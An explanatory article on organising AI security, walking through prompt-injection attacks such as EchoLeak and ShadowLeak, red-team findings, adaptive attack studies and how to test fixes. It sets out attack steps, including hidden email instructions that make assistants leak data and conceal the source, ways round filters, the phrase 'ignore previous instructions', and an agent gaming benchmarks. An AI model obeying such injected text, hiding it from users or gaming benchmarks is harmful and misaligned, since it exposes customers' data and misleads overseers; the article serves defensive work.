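# Who should own AI security: separate teams, existing security programmes and incident runbooks

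## What is AI security, and what is there to decide about who owns it?

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, their data and the systems they can reach from attack and misuse, and of limiting the damage when that protection fails. Organisations that build or use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) have to decide who does this work. Many already have people who protect their other computer systems, and could either make them responsible for the AI systems too or appoint specialists.

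An invented case shows why the choice of owner matters. A company runs an assistant that answers customer email and can look up customer records. Someone emails it instructions to look up a customer's account and send the details to an outside address, and the assistant does so. The company's security analysts see nothing they recognise as an attack, because an approved account sent an email through an approved tool, so they pass the matter to the product team. The product team thinks the model misbehaved and calls the data scientists, who say the supplier should explain it because the company rents the model. The supplier replies that the model worked as documented and that the company chose what the assistant could read and send. Each of them has a point, but the assistant continues to answer email while they argue.

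The quarrel is made up, but researchers have carried out the attack. In 2025 Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, copied a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how a hostile email led the copy to reply with customer data. Zenity had connected the copy to a test environment of the customer database Salesforce, so no real customer lost anything. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, Microsoft confirmed that this attack no longer works. The weakness remained, however, and the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records that another firm, Capsule Security, found a way to extract corporate data through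 public forms from agents on Copilot Studio and on Salesforce's own Agentforce. Both suppliers issued patches.

### How such an assistant works

The assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. The model keeps no record of earlier conversations. Ordinary software around it assembles the input afresh each time from the company's standing instructions, the customer's message and any other material the task needs, then passes the output on. Many systems also have guardrails, which are filters or rules that block or change the model's inputs, outputs or actions.

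A model from an outside supplier doesn't contain the company's returns policy, so the software searches for it in a collection of documents called the retrieval store. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a free guide from a volunteer community that writes about software security, describes the steps. The system collects documents, cuts them into passages and indexes them in advance. When a question comes in, it finds the passages that match best and adds them to the model's input. The customer doesn't see these passages, and an outsider may have written some of them.

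An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email or running code, as well as producing text. The model outputs the name of a tool and what to do with it, and the surrounding software carries out the request. In many agents, the result then goes back into the model's input and the cycle repeats. OWASP treats agency as a matter of degree, from a camera that opens a door to systems that plan and act in a loop without human intervention.

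Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text, and can mistake one for the other. An attacker can type the text in directly, or inject it indirectly through a document, email or web page that the model reads. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* gives the example of job applicants who hide white text on a white page of their résumé, telling any AI that summarises it to call them an excellent fit. If this works on a summarising tool, the recruiter gets a bad summary. If the target is an agent, the injection can trigger an action, as Microsoft (2026) points out in a later article.

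OWASP, crediting the programmer Simon Willison, says an agent can leak sensitive data only if three conditions are met: the attacker's text reaches the model, the model has access to the data, and there is some way to send the data out. The support assistant needs all three to do its job. In a large company, a different person may have approved each one.

### What belongs to AI security and what does not

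People most often confuse AI security with AI safety. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) separate the two by intent, with safety being about avoiding unintended harm and security about withstanding deliberate attack. They illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise may garble the message, and a checksum (a short number computed from the message) lets Bob notice. A checksum doesn't help against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and can compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Likewise, a self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but open to hackers, and a medical system may keep its data secure but give biased advice.

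Not everyone uses the words this way. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety risk. A team with "safety" in its name may therefore do work that another organisation calls security.

Safety and security also overlap in practice. An attacker who hijacks a car can cause a crash, and a model that accepts its inputs too readily is easier to attack. OWASP names human oversight and tight limits on what the system may do as measures that help with both. But Qi and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that measures that reduce accidental harm can still be too weak against an adversary. If the support assistant emails one customer's records to another, responders may not know for hours whether an attacker or a search fault caused it, and they have to act before they find out.

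Misuse is harder to classify, because someone who uses the company's assistant to write scam emails hasn't broken into anything. OWASP regards this as a matter of responsible use, separate from protecting the system. Microsoft lists deliberate misuse as its own group of risks, alongside classical security risks and malfunctions. The wider definition of AI security, which includes misuse, is more useful for deciding ownership, since somebody has to detect and stop the abuse however it is classified.

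AI governance covers policy and approval, which includes knowing where the organisation uses AI, assigning responsibilities, assessing the likely effects of a proposed system and checking that it complies with the law. In the example, the committee that approved an assistant for customer email was doing governance. Testing what a hostile email could make the assistant do was security work that someone should have done. Governance and security depend on each other particularly for the inventory of AI systems, because an organisation can't protect a system it hasn't recorded.

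Securing AI differs from using AI for defence. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three activities: securing AI systems, using AI to defend the organisation, and withstanding attackers who use AI. Protecting an assistant that handles first contact with customers is an example of the first. Using an AI tool to sort security alerts is an example of the second, though the tool also needs securing. Withstanding convincing scam emails written by AI is an example of the third.

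### What an ordinary security programme looks like

The NIST draft assumes that an organisation already has a security programme, meaning standing arrangements for security with people, policies, tools and a budget. The chief information security officer (CISO) usually answers for it. In a large company the work divides roughly as follows:

- The security operations centre (SOC) watches for attacks, often around the clock, and gives the first response.
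- Product security engineers find and fix weaknesses in the software the organisation builds.
- Incident responders establish what happened, limit the damage and restore normal operation.
- Risk and compliance staff judge which dangers deserve money and attention, and check the organisation against laws, standards and contracts.

Some organisations add an AI red team, which attacks their own AI systems to find failures before others do. A small firm may have one or two people doing all of this work and pay an outside company to run the SOC.

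NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) uses a legal definition of an incident, which covers any event that violates security policy or that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. The leaked customer record clearly qualifies. NIST notes that incident handlers once did almost all the work of a response, but that it now also involves lawyers, press officers, software developers, outside suppliers and "asset owners", such as the manager of the affected system. Senior leaders may reserve the most disruptive decisions for themselves, such as whether to shut down a critical service. With so many people involved, organisations often appoint an incident commander, who leads the response and makes the decisions but need not be the deepest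 technical expert.

Responders work from two kinds of document. A playbook is the general plan for one type of incident, covering aims, roles, decisions and communication. A runbook gives the ordered steps for carrying out a playbook on a particular system, each with an owner, a tool and a check that the step worked. In an example from the network security company Cato Networks, a playbook for ransomware (malicious software that locks data until the victim pays) uses a separate runbook for disabling user accounts. For the support assistant, the playbook would cover whether to take it offline and who informs the customer. The runbook would name the person who removes the assistant's permission to send email, the console they use, and the test message that confirms the permission is gone. The terms overlap in practice. NIST, for example, describes playbooks as giving people actionable steps,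 which others would call a runbook.

### Three kinds of organisation

How much AI security an organisation has to own depends on how it gets its AI. The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and one that uses it in a product or process is a deployer. Deployers differ considerably, so three kinds of organisation are worth distinguishing.

Some organisations only use AI tools that they buy, such as a chatbot subscription or an office suite with a built-in assistant. They decide which tools staff may use, what data may go into them and which documents an assistant may search. Microsoft warns that an assistant makes it much easier to find files that too many people already had permission to open. These organisations also have to ask the supplier where the model runs, what it logs and how long it keeps the data, and they have to deal with staff who use unapproved tools.

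Others, like the company with the support assistant, build their own products on models that someone else trained. If the supplier hosts the model, OWASP leaves the customer responsible for the application, prompts, retrieved data, identities, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring. A company that runs an outside model on its own machines must also check that the model files are intact, isolate them and keep them patched.

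The remaining kind trains models, as AI laboratories do. These organisations are responsible for the training data, the training process, the evaluation of the finished model and the decision to release it, and they must also protect the model from theft. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own data. It falls in between when a supplier hosts the model, because the customer and the supplier share responsibility.

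A single product can combine all of these, so OWASP advises recording responsibilities for each component rather than for the whole product. Under OWASP's division, the supplier in the opening case was largely right that the company was responsible for what the assistant could read and send, but this does not settle who inside the company was responsible.

### The four placements

The company has to settle who has the authority to make each decision, such as who may switch the assistant off at three in the morning. NIST recommends that an organisation's incident policy state which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down systems. The company also has to settle where in the organisation the people responsible for AI security sit and whom they report to. There are four basic placements, and the support assistant can be used to illustrate each.

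- No special owner: the existing teams treat the assistant like any other software, and the SOC analyst who takes the call about the leaked record has never worked on an AI system.
- Specialists inside product teams: an engineer who knows about prompt injection sits with the people who built the assistant and reports to the head of that product.
- A dedicated team inside the security programme: a small AI security group reports to the CISO, and the SOC calls it in when an alert involves a model.
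- A function outside the security programme: a separate AI or safety department, which does not report to the CISO, takes charge when the assistant fails, whether or not an attacker was behind it.

Having no special owner can be a deliberate choice or an oversight. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, describes the oversight, in which companies develop and introduce AI without involving their security teams. It suggests that leaders may see AI as a purely technical advance, colleagues may doubt that security staff have the skills, and departments may not talk to one another, but it does not measure how common these reasons are. Organisations can also combine placements, for example with a central team under the CISO and specialists in the two or three products that carry the most risk.

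## How does securing a generative system differ from securing other software?

Whether AI security needs an owner of its own depends partly on how much of the work is new. Security teams already follow a cycle for ordinary software in which they model the threat, prevent what they can, test the result, find the attacks that get through, fix the weakness and verify the fix. The same cycle works for a generative system, and much of what these teams know carries over at every step. Most of the differences arise because a generative system receives instructions and data through a single channel, which makes prompt injection possible.

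### Instructions and data in one channel

The nearest relative of prompt injection in ordinary software is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into a query:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

A visitor can type `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a surname. The quotation mark after the x ends the surname, and the rest adds a condition that is true of every customer, so the database returns all of them.

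Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database has already fixed the structure of the command, so it looks for a customer whose surname is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. The programmer doesn't have to recognise attacks, because no wording can turn the text into a command.

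Language models have no equivalent. Everything in a model's input, whoever wrote it, forms one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and the model calculates which token is likely to come next. Developers can label the parts and train the model to put the company's instructions first. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, an "instruction hierarchy" that ranks instructions from the system, the developer and the user above text returned by a tool. But the model has only been trained to follow that ranking, whereas a database enforces its rule in code.

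In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He reports that many security professionals with web experience assume the two attacks are alike. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with little authority tricks into using its greater authority on their behalf. Developers can repair the classic kind, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion less likely and limit the damage. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, they should consider not using a language model for the job.

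### Modelling the threat

Engineers model threats by working out who might attack a system, how, and to what effect. OWASP suggests that anyone connecting a model to a product should ask what the model can read, disclose, modify or trigger, and with whose privileges. A security engineer would ask the same questions about other software, such as a payroll program.

An engineer can read a payroll program's code and rule out some behaviour. For a language model, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises assuming that it can produce any output once it receives untrusted input, and that private information in its input can appear in its output. David C puts the worst case for an agent at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. If a support assistant can open any customer's record, the threat model should assume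 that everyone who can email the assistant can do the same.

The threat model also goes out of date in a new way, because replacing a model with a more capable one can open a route for attackers even when the company's own code stays the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, a way of writing text as letters and digits. A large model may be able to read malicious instructions in base64, while a smaller model can't, so the attack doesn't work on it. Microsoft advises customers to update the threat model continuously, and a change of model is a good time to do so.

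### Preventing the attack

Access control works almost the same way in generative systems as in other software. Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity, with only the permissions its job requires, and using ordinary code, never the model, to make access decisions. Microsoft extends the old principle of least privilege to "least agency", under which an agent should also have only the tools it needs.

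David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. The support assistant could then search the public returns policy while reading a stranger's email, but it couldn't open customer records. If the sender had logged in, ordinary code could let it open that customer's record and no other. An injected instruction might still work on the model, but any lookup beyond the sender's access would fail. However, the assistant could no longer help with requests that need wider access, such as one from a relative writing on a customer's behalf.

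Secrets such as passwords and access keys need the same protection in a generative system as in other software. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) describes MathGPT, a prototype that solved maths problems by having a model write Python code and then running it. Researchers worded a request so that the code printed the machine's secret settings, including a key to a paid service. The long-standing remedy is to keep keys where code that outsiders can influence can't read them.

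Checks on suppliers carry over too, but they can miss harmful behaviour that was trained into a model. A company that downloads a model can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the one the supplier published. A match confirms that nobody altered the file on the way, but someone may still have trained the model to misbehave when a particular phrase appears.

Filters that look for hostile text are the least dependable added defence. David C warns against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword the request in endless ways. He would rather see effort go into ordinary code that limits what the system can do.

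### The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak is a useful case because the people involved handled it like any other software flaw, although the attack began with a plainly worded email. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security discovered it in January 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the discoverers' account:

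1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains no attachment or malware, only text that reads like a business request.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot writes an answer that includes an image whose web address contains sensitive data.
4. The employee's program fetches the image automatically, and the request delivers the data to the attacker.

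The employee did not click on anything. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the answer did not show where the problem came from.

Microsoft had three defences. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the attacker had phrased them as if for the human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common way. The browser refused to load images from unapproved sites, so the attacker routed the request through a Microsoft Teams address on the approved list. Only the classifier failed because of how language works, and the other two failures would be familiar to any web security engineer. Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to long-standing controls such as least privilege and boundary protection.

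The response followed the usual course. Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. The severity scores were also in the standard format, although they differed. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

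*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot that exploited the same kind of flaw, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot gather sensitive information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link, which the user then had to click. That fix evidently didn't prevent EchoLeak, and attackers could find another route even after the EchoLeak fix, because Copilot still has to read emails from strangers.

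### Testing the system

Most of a generative system is ordinary software, so ordinary security tests still find flaws. The 100-product study covers more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024 on over 100 products, some of them bare models and others complete applications. For each operation, the testers describe the system, the person they are imitating, the methods, the weakness and the impact. They start from a possible harm and work back to the ways it could happen. They may imitate an ordinary user instead of an attacker, because ordinary users can also trigger failures.

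Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this experience but don't measure how often attacks succeed. One of their main findings is that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones. For example, a model that accepted both images and text usually refused a typed request for illegal content, but often complied when the testers wrote the request on a picture. Attacks on the whole system also tend to work better than attacks on the model alone. Automation helped the testers test more widely, but people still had to decide which risks mattered and judge specialised or ambiguous answers.

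One of the five cases that the study describes in detail concerned an ordinary software weakness. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and a malicious file could make the service access the company's internal network. The service's owners updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The other four cases concerned model behaviour: the picture attack, an automated telephone scam, a chatbot's replies to people in distress, and gender bias in an image generator. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate their lessons, so one in five is not an estimate of how often ordinary weaknesses are to blame, but they complain that discussions of generative AI security tend to overlook such weaknesses.

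Some attacks require knowledge of both models and code. In one operation, testers used prompt injections in a language that is rare in training data to learn the names of a system's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A tester who knew only one of the two fields would probably have missed part of that route.

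### How well defences against prompt injection hold

The result of a prompt injection test depends heavily on who does the attacking. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts users write to get round a model's own rules). Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, usually after trying a fixed list of known ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, a defence that marks parts of the input so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Microsoft recommends Spotlighting to its customers, and it may still stop careless attackers, which is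 roughly the value Nasr and colleagues see in filters.

Persistent attackers can break a model even when few of their attempts succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted only if the model took the target action and concealed the attack in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas. They could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker often can't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to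 a single turn.

Those models are no longer the newest, and developers have made progress since. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack other models, rewarding it for successful injections and rewarding the defending models for resisting them. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It also found more attacks than human testers did. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, people broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 their most robust model yet, but write that robustness "remains far from solved".

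The newest evidence supports this. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Google DeepMind in which 16 cooperating agents attacked a range of models in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 tries at each. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. When weaker Gemini models did the attacking, Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model, held out in all 100 scenarios over the first 150 tries (a second analysis gives 99.1% for one of the attackers). With Argon as the attacker, the number fell to 87 after 150 tries and 66 after all 320. Three leading models that anyone can download and run (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each held out in just one scenario.

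These figures are for models tested without their usual filters. The attackers' goals were also harmless, such as logging someone's vital signs during a tutoring task, so the models' training to avoid harmful acts didn't help. In a separate trial, Kurakin and colleagues attacked an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, through Google's commercial service with its outer defences switched on. They succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries, while a publicly available attack tool succeeded in 2.

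Researchers disagree about how prompt injection will develop. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect it to follow the path of the buffer overflow, a memory-handling flaw that was rampant in the early 2000s and that layered defences have since largely contained. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 after a decade in which websites spread faster than good security habits. The buffer overflow may be too hopeful a comparison, because David C counts it among the flaws where engineers can enforce a separation between data and instructions, and nobody has found a way to do that inside a language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that current techniques reduce the risk without eliminating it.

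### Finding and fixing an attack

Detecting a successful attack still depends on logs, alerts and people who read them, but the logs have to contain different information. In the opening case, only the wording of an email revealed the attack. OWASP's incident guide accordingly treats prompts as possible signs of compromise, alongside the usual network traffic and system logs. David C suggests looking at the model's full input and output, as well as its use of tools. He adds that failed tool calls deserve attention, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. But full logs contain whatever customers wrote, so they need as much protection as the customer database.

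Users are poor at detecting attacks because an agent can carry out an attacker's instruction and then give an innocent-looking answer, as EchoLeak and the competition both showed. The company's own monitoring may miss the attack as well. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on a ChatGPT research agent with access to a Gmail inbox. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent visit an attacker's web address and send data from the inbox with the request. The request came from the supplier's side, so it might have left no trace in the user's browser or on the company's network. A company that rents such an agent needs to agree beforehand with the supplier on which logs it will receive.

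Fixing an ordinary flaw usually means changing the faulty code. The owners of the video service removed the weakness by replacing FFmpeg. When a model follows an injected instruction, there is no faulty line to correct, and even the model's developer may be unable to explain why that wording worked. The company can reword its standing instructions, add a filter or ask the supplier for a better-trained model, but these only change how likely an attack is to succeed. It can also remove the model's permission to take an action, which prevents that action however the attacker words the request.

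*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, found that newer or more capable models were not consistently more robust, so upgrading the model isn't a dependable fix. An AI judge counted 26.3% of attacks on GPT-5 as successful, compared with 12.6% on the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model. Upgrading from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 would have helped, but moving from Nano to GPT-5 would have made a company more vulnerable.

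### Verifying the fix

Someone who has updated FFmpeg can replay the malicious video to see whether the attack still works. Fixes for prompt injection are harder to test. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed, so a single failure after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. Testers have to repeat the attack and count how often it succeeds.

Suppose the testers send the support assistant the same hostile email 200 times and the assistant leaks data 8 times, a rate of 4%. The company rewords the assistant's instructions and adds a filter. The testers send the email another 100 times, and nothing leaks. This is encouraging, because 100 clean tries would happen less than 2% of the time if the rate were still 4%. But they would happen about 13% of the time if the rate were 2%, so the fix may only have halved the leak rate.

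If the true leak rate is p, the chance that n independent tries all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound, the highest rate that remains plausible, is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. It is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean tries the true rate could still be about 3%, and showing that it is below 0.5% takes about 600 clean tries. A single leak among those 600 raises the bound to about 0.8%, and testers would then need around 950 tries in total, with no further leak, to get it below 0.5%.

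| Clean tries | Highest plausible rate | Chance of at least one leak in 100 more emails at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

All of this assumes that the attacker keeps sending the same email. A real attacker who notices that it has stopped working will write another, and the 600 clean tries are no evidence about that one. The new attempts also aren't independent of each other, because the attacker learns from each failure. The experiment by Kurakin and colleagues shows how large the error can be. Gemini 4 Argon withstood the weaker attackers in 100 scenarios out of 100, which by the same rule would put the true share of scenarios those attackers could break at no more than 3%. The stronger attacker broke 13 of the 100 with the same number of tries, and 34 with about twice as many.

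A careful team would therefore replay the original email and also give a capable tester full knowledge of the fix and a set amount of time to get past it. Nasr and colleagues likewise advise that human testers should know which defences they face. "Nobody broke it in three days" sounds less impressive than "below 0.5%", but it is better evidence about a determined attacker. The result also goes out of date when the model changes or attackers improve. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe is now a recurring event, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists repeated rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

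A fix is much easier to verify when it removes a permission. If the company stops the assistant from sending email to outside addresses, a tester can try sending one from the assistant's account and check that the mail server refuses it. The wording of the customer's email no longer matters, so the tester doesn't have to estimate how often an attack succeeds. The tester still has to look for other ways data could get out, and EchoLeak shows that it can leave through an image.

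### New skills and extended procedures

Much of this only requires extending existing procedures. The people who manage accounts can also manage those used by agents, and purchasing staff can ask suppliers about models and logs. The SOC can collect prompts and tool calls along with other records, though its analysts will need help reading them at first. The process for receiving and tracking vulnerability reports worked for EchoLeak without any special provision for AI.

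Other parts call for skills that an experienced security team may not have. Someone has to design systems in which untrusted text can't reach a powerful tool, and David C's remarks about his web security colleagues suggest that experience alone doesn't teach this and can even mislead. Someone also has to attack the system adaptively and know what it does and doesn't establish when tests find no problems. Ordinary security testers can probably learn much of this work, given how often Bullwinkel and colleagues succeeded with simple, handwritten attacks.

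The strongest testing is harder to bring in-house. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with computing power comparable to some of its largest training runs of that type, which no ordinary deployer could match. The swarm that Kurakin and colleagues used would be easier to reproduce, because it ran existing models with no special training. A large company could plausibly build something similar, but a small one would have to hire outside testers or rely on what its supplier reports.

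## Should AI security be a separate team or part of the existing security programme?

The question combines the choice of whether to have AI security specialists with the choice of whom they report to. A small AI security group under the CISO is both a separate team and part of the existing programme, so people who seem to disagree about placement sometimes want the same thing. They disagree more over whether ordinary security staff can learn the work, and whether the people who build AI systems should also answer for their security.

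### The case for the existing programme

Rob van der Veer founded the OWASP AI Exchange, the project that publishes OWASP's guide to AI security. In a conference talk, *AI is just software*, van der Veer (2024) told security professionals that AI needs teams, testing, training and documentation, all of which they already know. He advises organisations to add AI threats and controls to their existing security programme. The Exchange's *General controls* makes the security programme responsible for threats specific to AI and states that there is "no need for an isolated secure development framework for AI".

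Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, also says that "AI is just software", according to the security news site Decipher. She complains that people talk about AI as if it were "some unique monster". CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wants AI incident management and AI product security to follow existing practices. CISA has nothing to sell, but Google sells AI and security products, and van der Veer's employer, Software Improvement Group, advises companies on their software.

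One reason for this view is that many AI failures run through controls that security teams already operate. Yonatan Zunger of Microsoft suggests a test in which someone takes an ordinary employee's account and asks Copilot's Researcher mode about a confidential project. If it finds anything, too many people had permission to open a file. The people who manage access have to correct that, and a separate AI team could only pass the problem on to them. (The test requires Copilot, which Microsoft sells.)

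Van der Veer gives an example from the software supply chain. ChatGPT wrote code that used a package called `arangodb`, which didn't exist; the real one is `arangojs`. An attacker who knows the model makes this mistake can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for programmers to install it. A company that allows only approved packages would block it, whether the wrong name came from a model or a typing error.

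Phil Venables, formerly the CISO of Google Cloud, reaches a similar conclusion from experience. In a 2026 interview on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, he predicts thousands of attack techniques over the years and would rather organise the work around five kinds of control: software lifecycle, data governance, operational limits such as circuit breakers, identity and access, and continuous testing. Most security programmes already include some version of these. Venables still advises Google Cloud and invests in young cybersecurity companies as a partner at Ballistic Ventures. Neither he nor van der Veer counts incidents to show what share of AI failures these controls would have stopped.

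Separation can also leave AI work outside the normal rules. "It's almost like AI teams work in a separate room without rules," van der Veer says in Escape's *AI Security*, an interview on a security vendor's blog. In his employer's collection of software systems, automated tests made up 2% of the code in AI systems, compared with 43% across the whole collection. The figures concern code quality and don't prove that isolation caused the difference. AI engineers often work with real personal data, which ordinary developers normally avoid, so careless habits can be harmful.

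A separate AI security team could repeat the mistake by keeping its own inventory, access rules and alert queue. The company would pay for some controls twice, and the SOC would have a reason to leave every alert about the support assistant to the AI security team.

Attacks also cross between AI and the company's other systems. EchoLeak started with an email, passed through a language model and sent data out through a web address that the browser trusted. A team responsible only for the model would have controlled just one of those three stages.

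### What integration depends on

Extending the existing programme works only if the programme is sound. Venables says that many organisations manage their software supply badly and that very few have well-developed data governance. If a company doesn't know which accounts can open its customer database, adding "AI agents" to the access policy won't help much. A separate team would have the same problem, because it would depend on the same accounts and logs.

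The skills of the programme's staff also matter. Venables recalls that security teams in the 1990s were mostly engineers, who had to build many of their own tools. As regulation grew in the 2000s, many teams turned to risk and compliance, and he thinks the best ones now look like engineering teams again. A team of engineers can probably learn to secure an agent, but a team that mainly writes policies and checks compliance would probably write another policy instead.

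OWASP supports integration, but it considers AI systems typically harder to secure than other systems and warns that measures applied to AI often can't offer the assurance people expect from other software. It describes most of the necessary controls as conventional "unless you are training your own model", so the case for relying on the existing programme is much stronger for a company that rents a model than for one that trains its own.

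### The case for a dedicated team

Sander Schulhoff, who runs AI red teaming competitions, thinks security staff often don't ask what would happen if someone tricked an AI model. In *Sander Schulhoff 2.0* on Lenny's Podcast, he says he has repeatedly seen security professionals overlook this in systems that, like MathGPT, run code a model has written. He accepts that most practitioners now know AI adds something new, but guesses that they miss this risk because AI seems too clever to fool.

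Someone who understood both fields would ask where the code runs. If it runs on the application's own server, Schulhoff would move it into a container, an isolated environment on another system. He regards prompt injection as "completely solved" in that case, which is a little too confident, since the container must also have no secrets and no open route to the company's network. Security engineers have used containers for years, but the team lacked someone who noticed that it needed one.

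His other example is CaMeL, a technique from Google that limits an agent's permissions based on the user's request. If a user asks for a summary of today's email, the agent gets permission to read the inbox but not to send anything, so an instruction hidden in an email can't make it forward data. The technique doesn't help when the user asks the agent to read email and forward some of it, because that task needs both permissions. It can also require developers to rebuild much of the system. Someone has to know the technique exists, judge whether it suits the product and persuade the product team to do the work.

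Schulhoff recommends having an AI security researcher on the team, but doesn't conclude that AI security needs its own department. He says cybersecurity professionals are the only people who can help much in the short term, mainly by getting permissions right. He also sells a course that combines AI security and cybersecurity.

Charles Givre is more optimistic about ordinary security staff. They already know how to look for ways to break a system, argues Givre, in *Why Security Teams Should Own AI Red-Teaming*, and this is harder to teach than the technology. He lists four things they need to learn:

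- how software assembles the model's input
- how a system retrieves documents
- what the permissions on an agent's tools allow
- how to test something that fails only some of the time

None of these, he says, requires a background in machine learning. Givre also has a course to sell, his being for security practitioners.

Givre suggests that beginners start with Garak, a tool that automatically tries a set of attacks on a model. That is a reasonable first exercise, but Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break defences that had held up against fixed lists of attacks. A team that stopped at the scanner would learn the basic terms but could still badly overestimate its protection. Givre is probably right about the basics, but the need for adaptive testing is a better argument for specialists.

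Gary McGraw helped to establish software security as a field and now runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a non-profit research group. He says in *Silver Bullet Security Podcast 154* (2026) that machine learning brings architectural flaws and challenges "that traditional software security can't touch". If he is right, a security team needs new knowledge, but the people who have it could still report to the CISO. McGraw's *Biography* lists advisory roles at several companies, including a past one at CalypsoAI, an AI security firm that F5 has since bought.

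*No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from his Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, gives another reason to want someone who can judge evidence about models. It cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that an AI agent could exploit eight prominent benchmarks to get nearly perfect scores without completing a single task. A purchasing manager comparing two suppliers' scores wouldn't know this, and an ordinary security engineer might not either.

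The remaining argument for a dedicated team is that security staff with many other duties will be tempted to postpone AI security. They already deal with unpatched servers, audits and alerts, which come with deadlines and established routines, while AI security has few of either. Venables says everyone agrees they should "do agent security", but "nobody really knows what that means" until somebody breaks it into tasks, such as checking the files that tell agents how to do their work.

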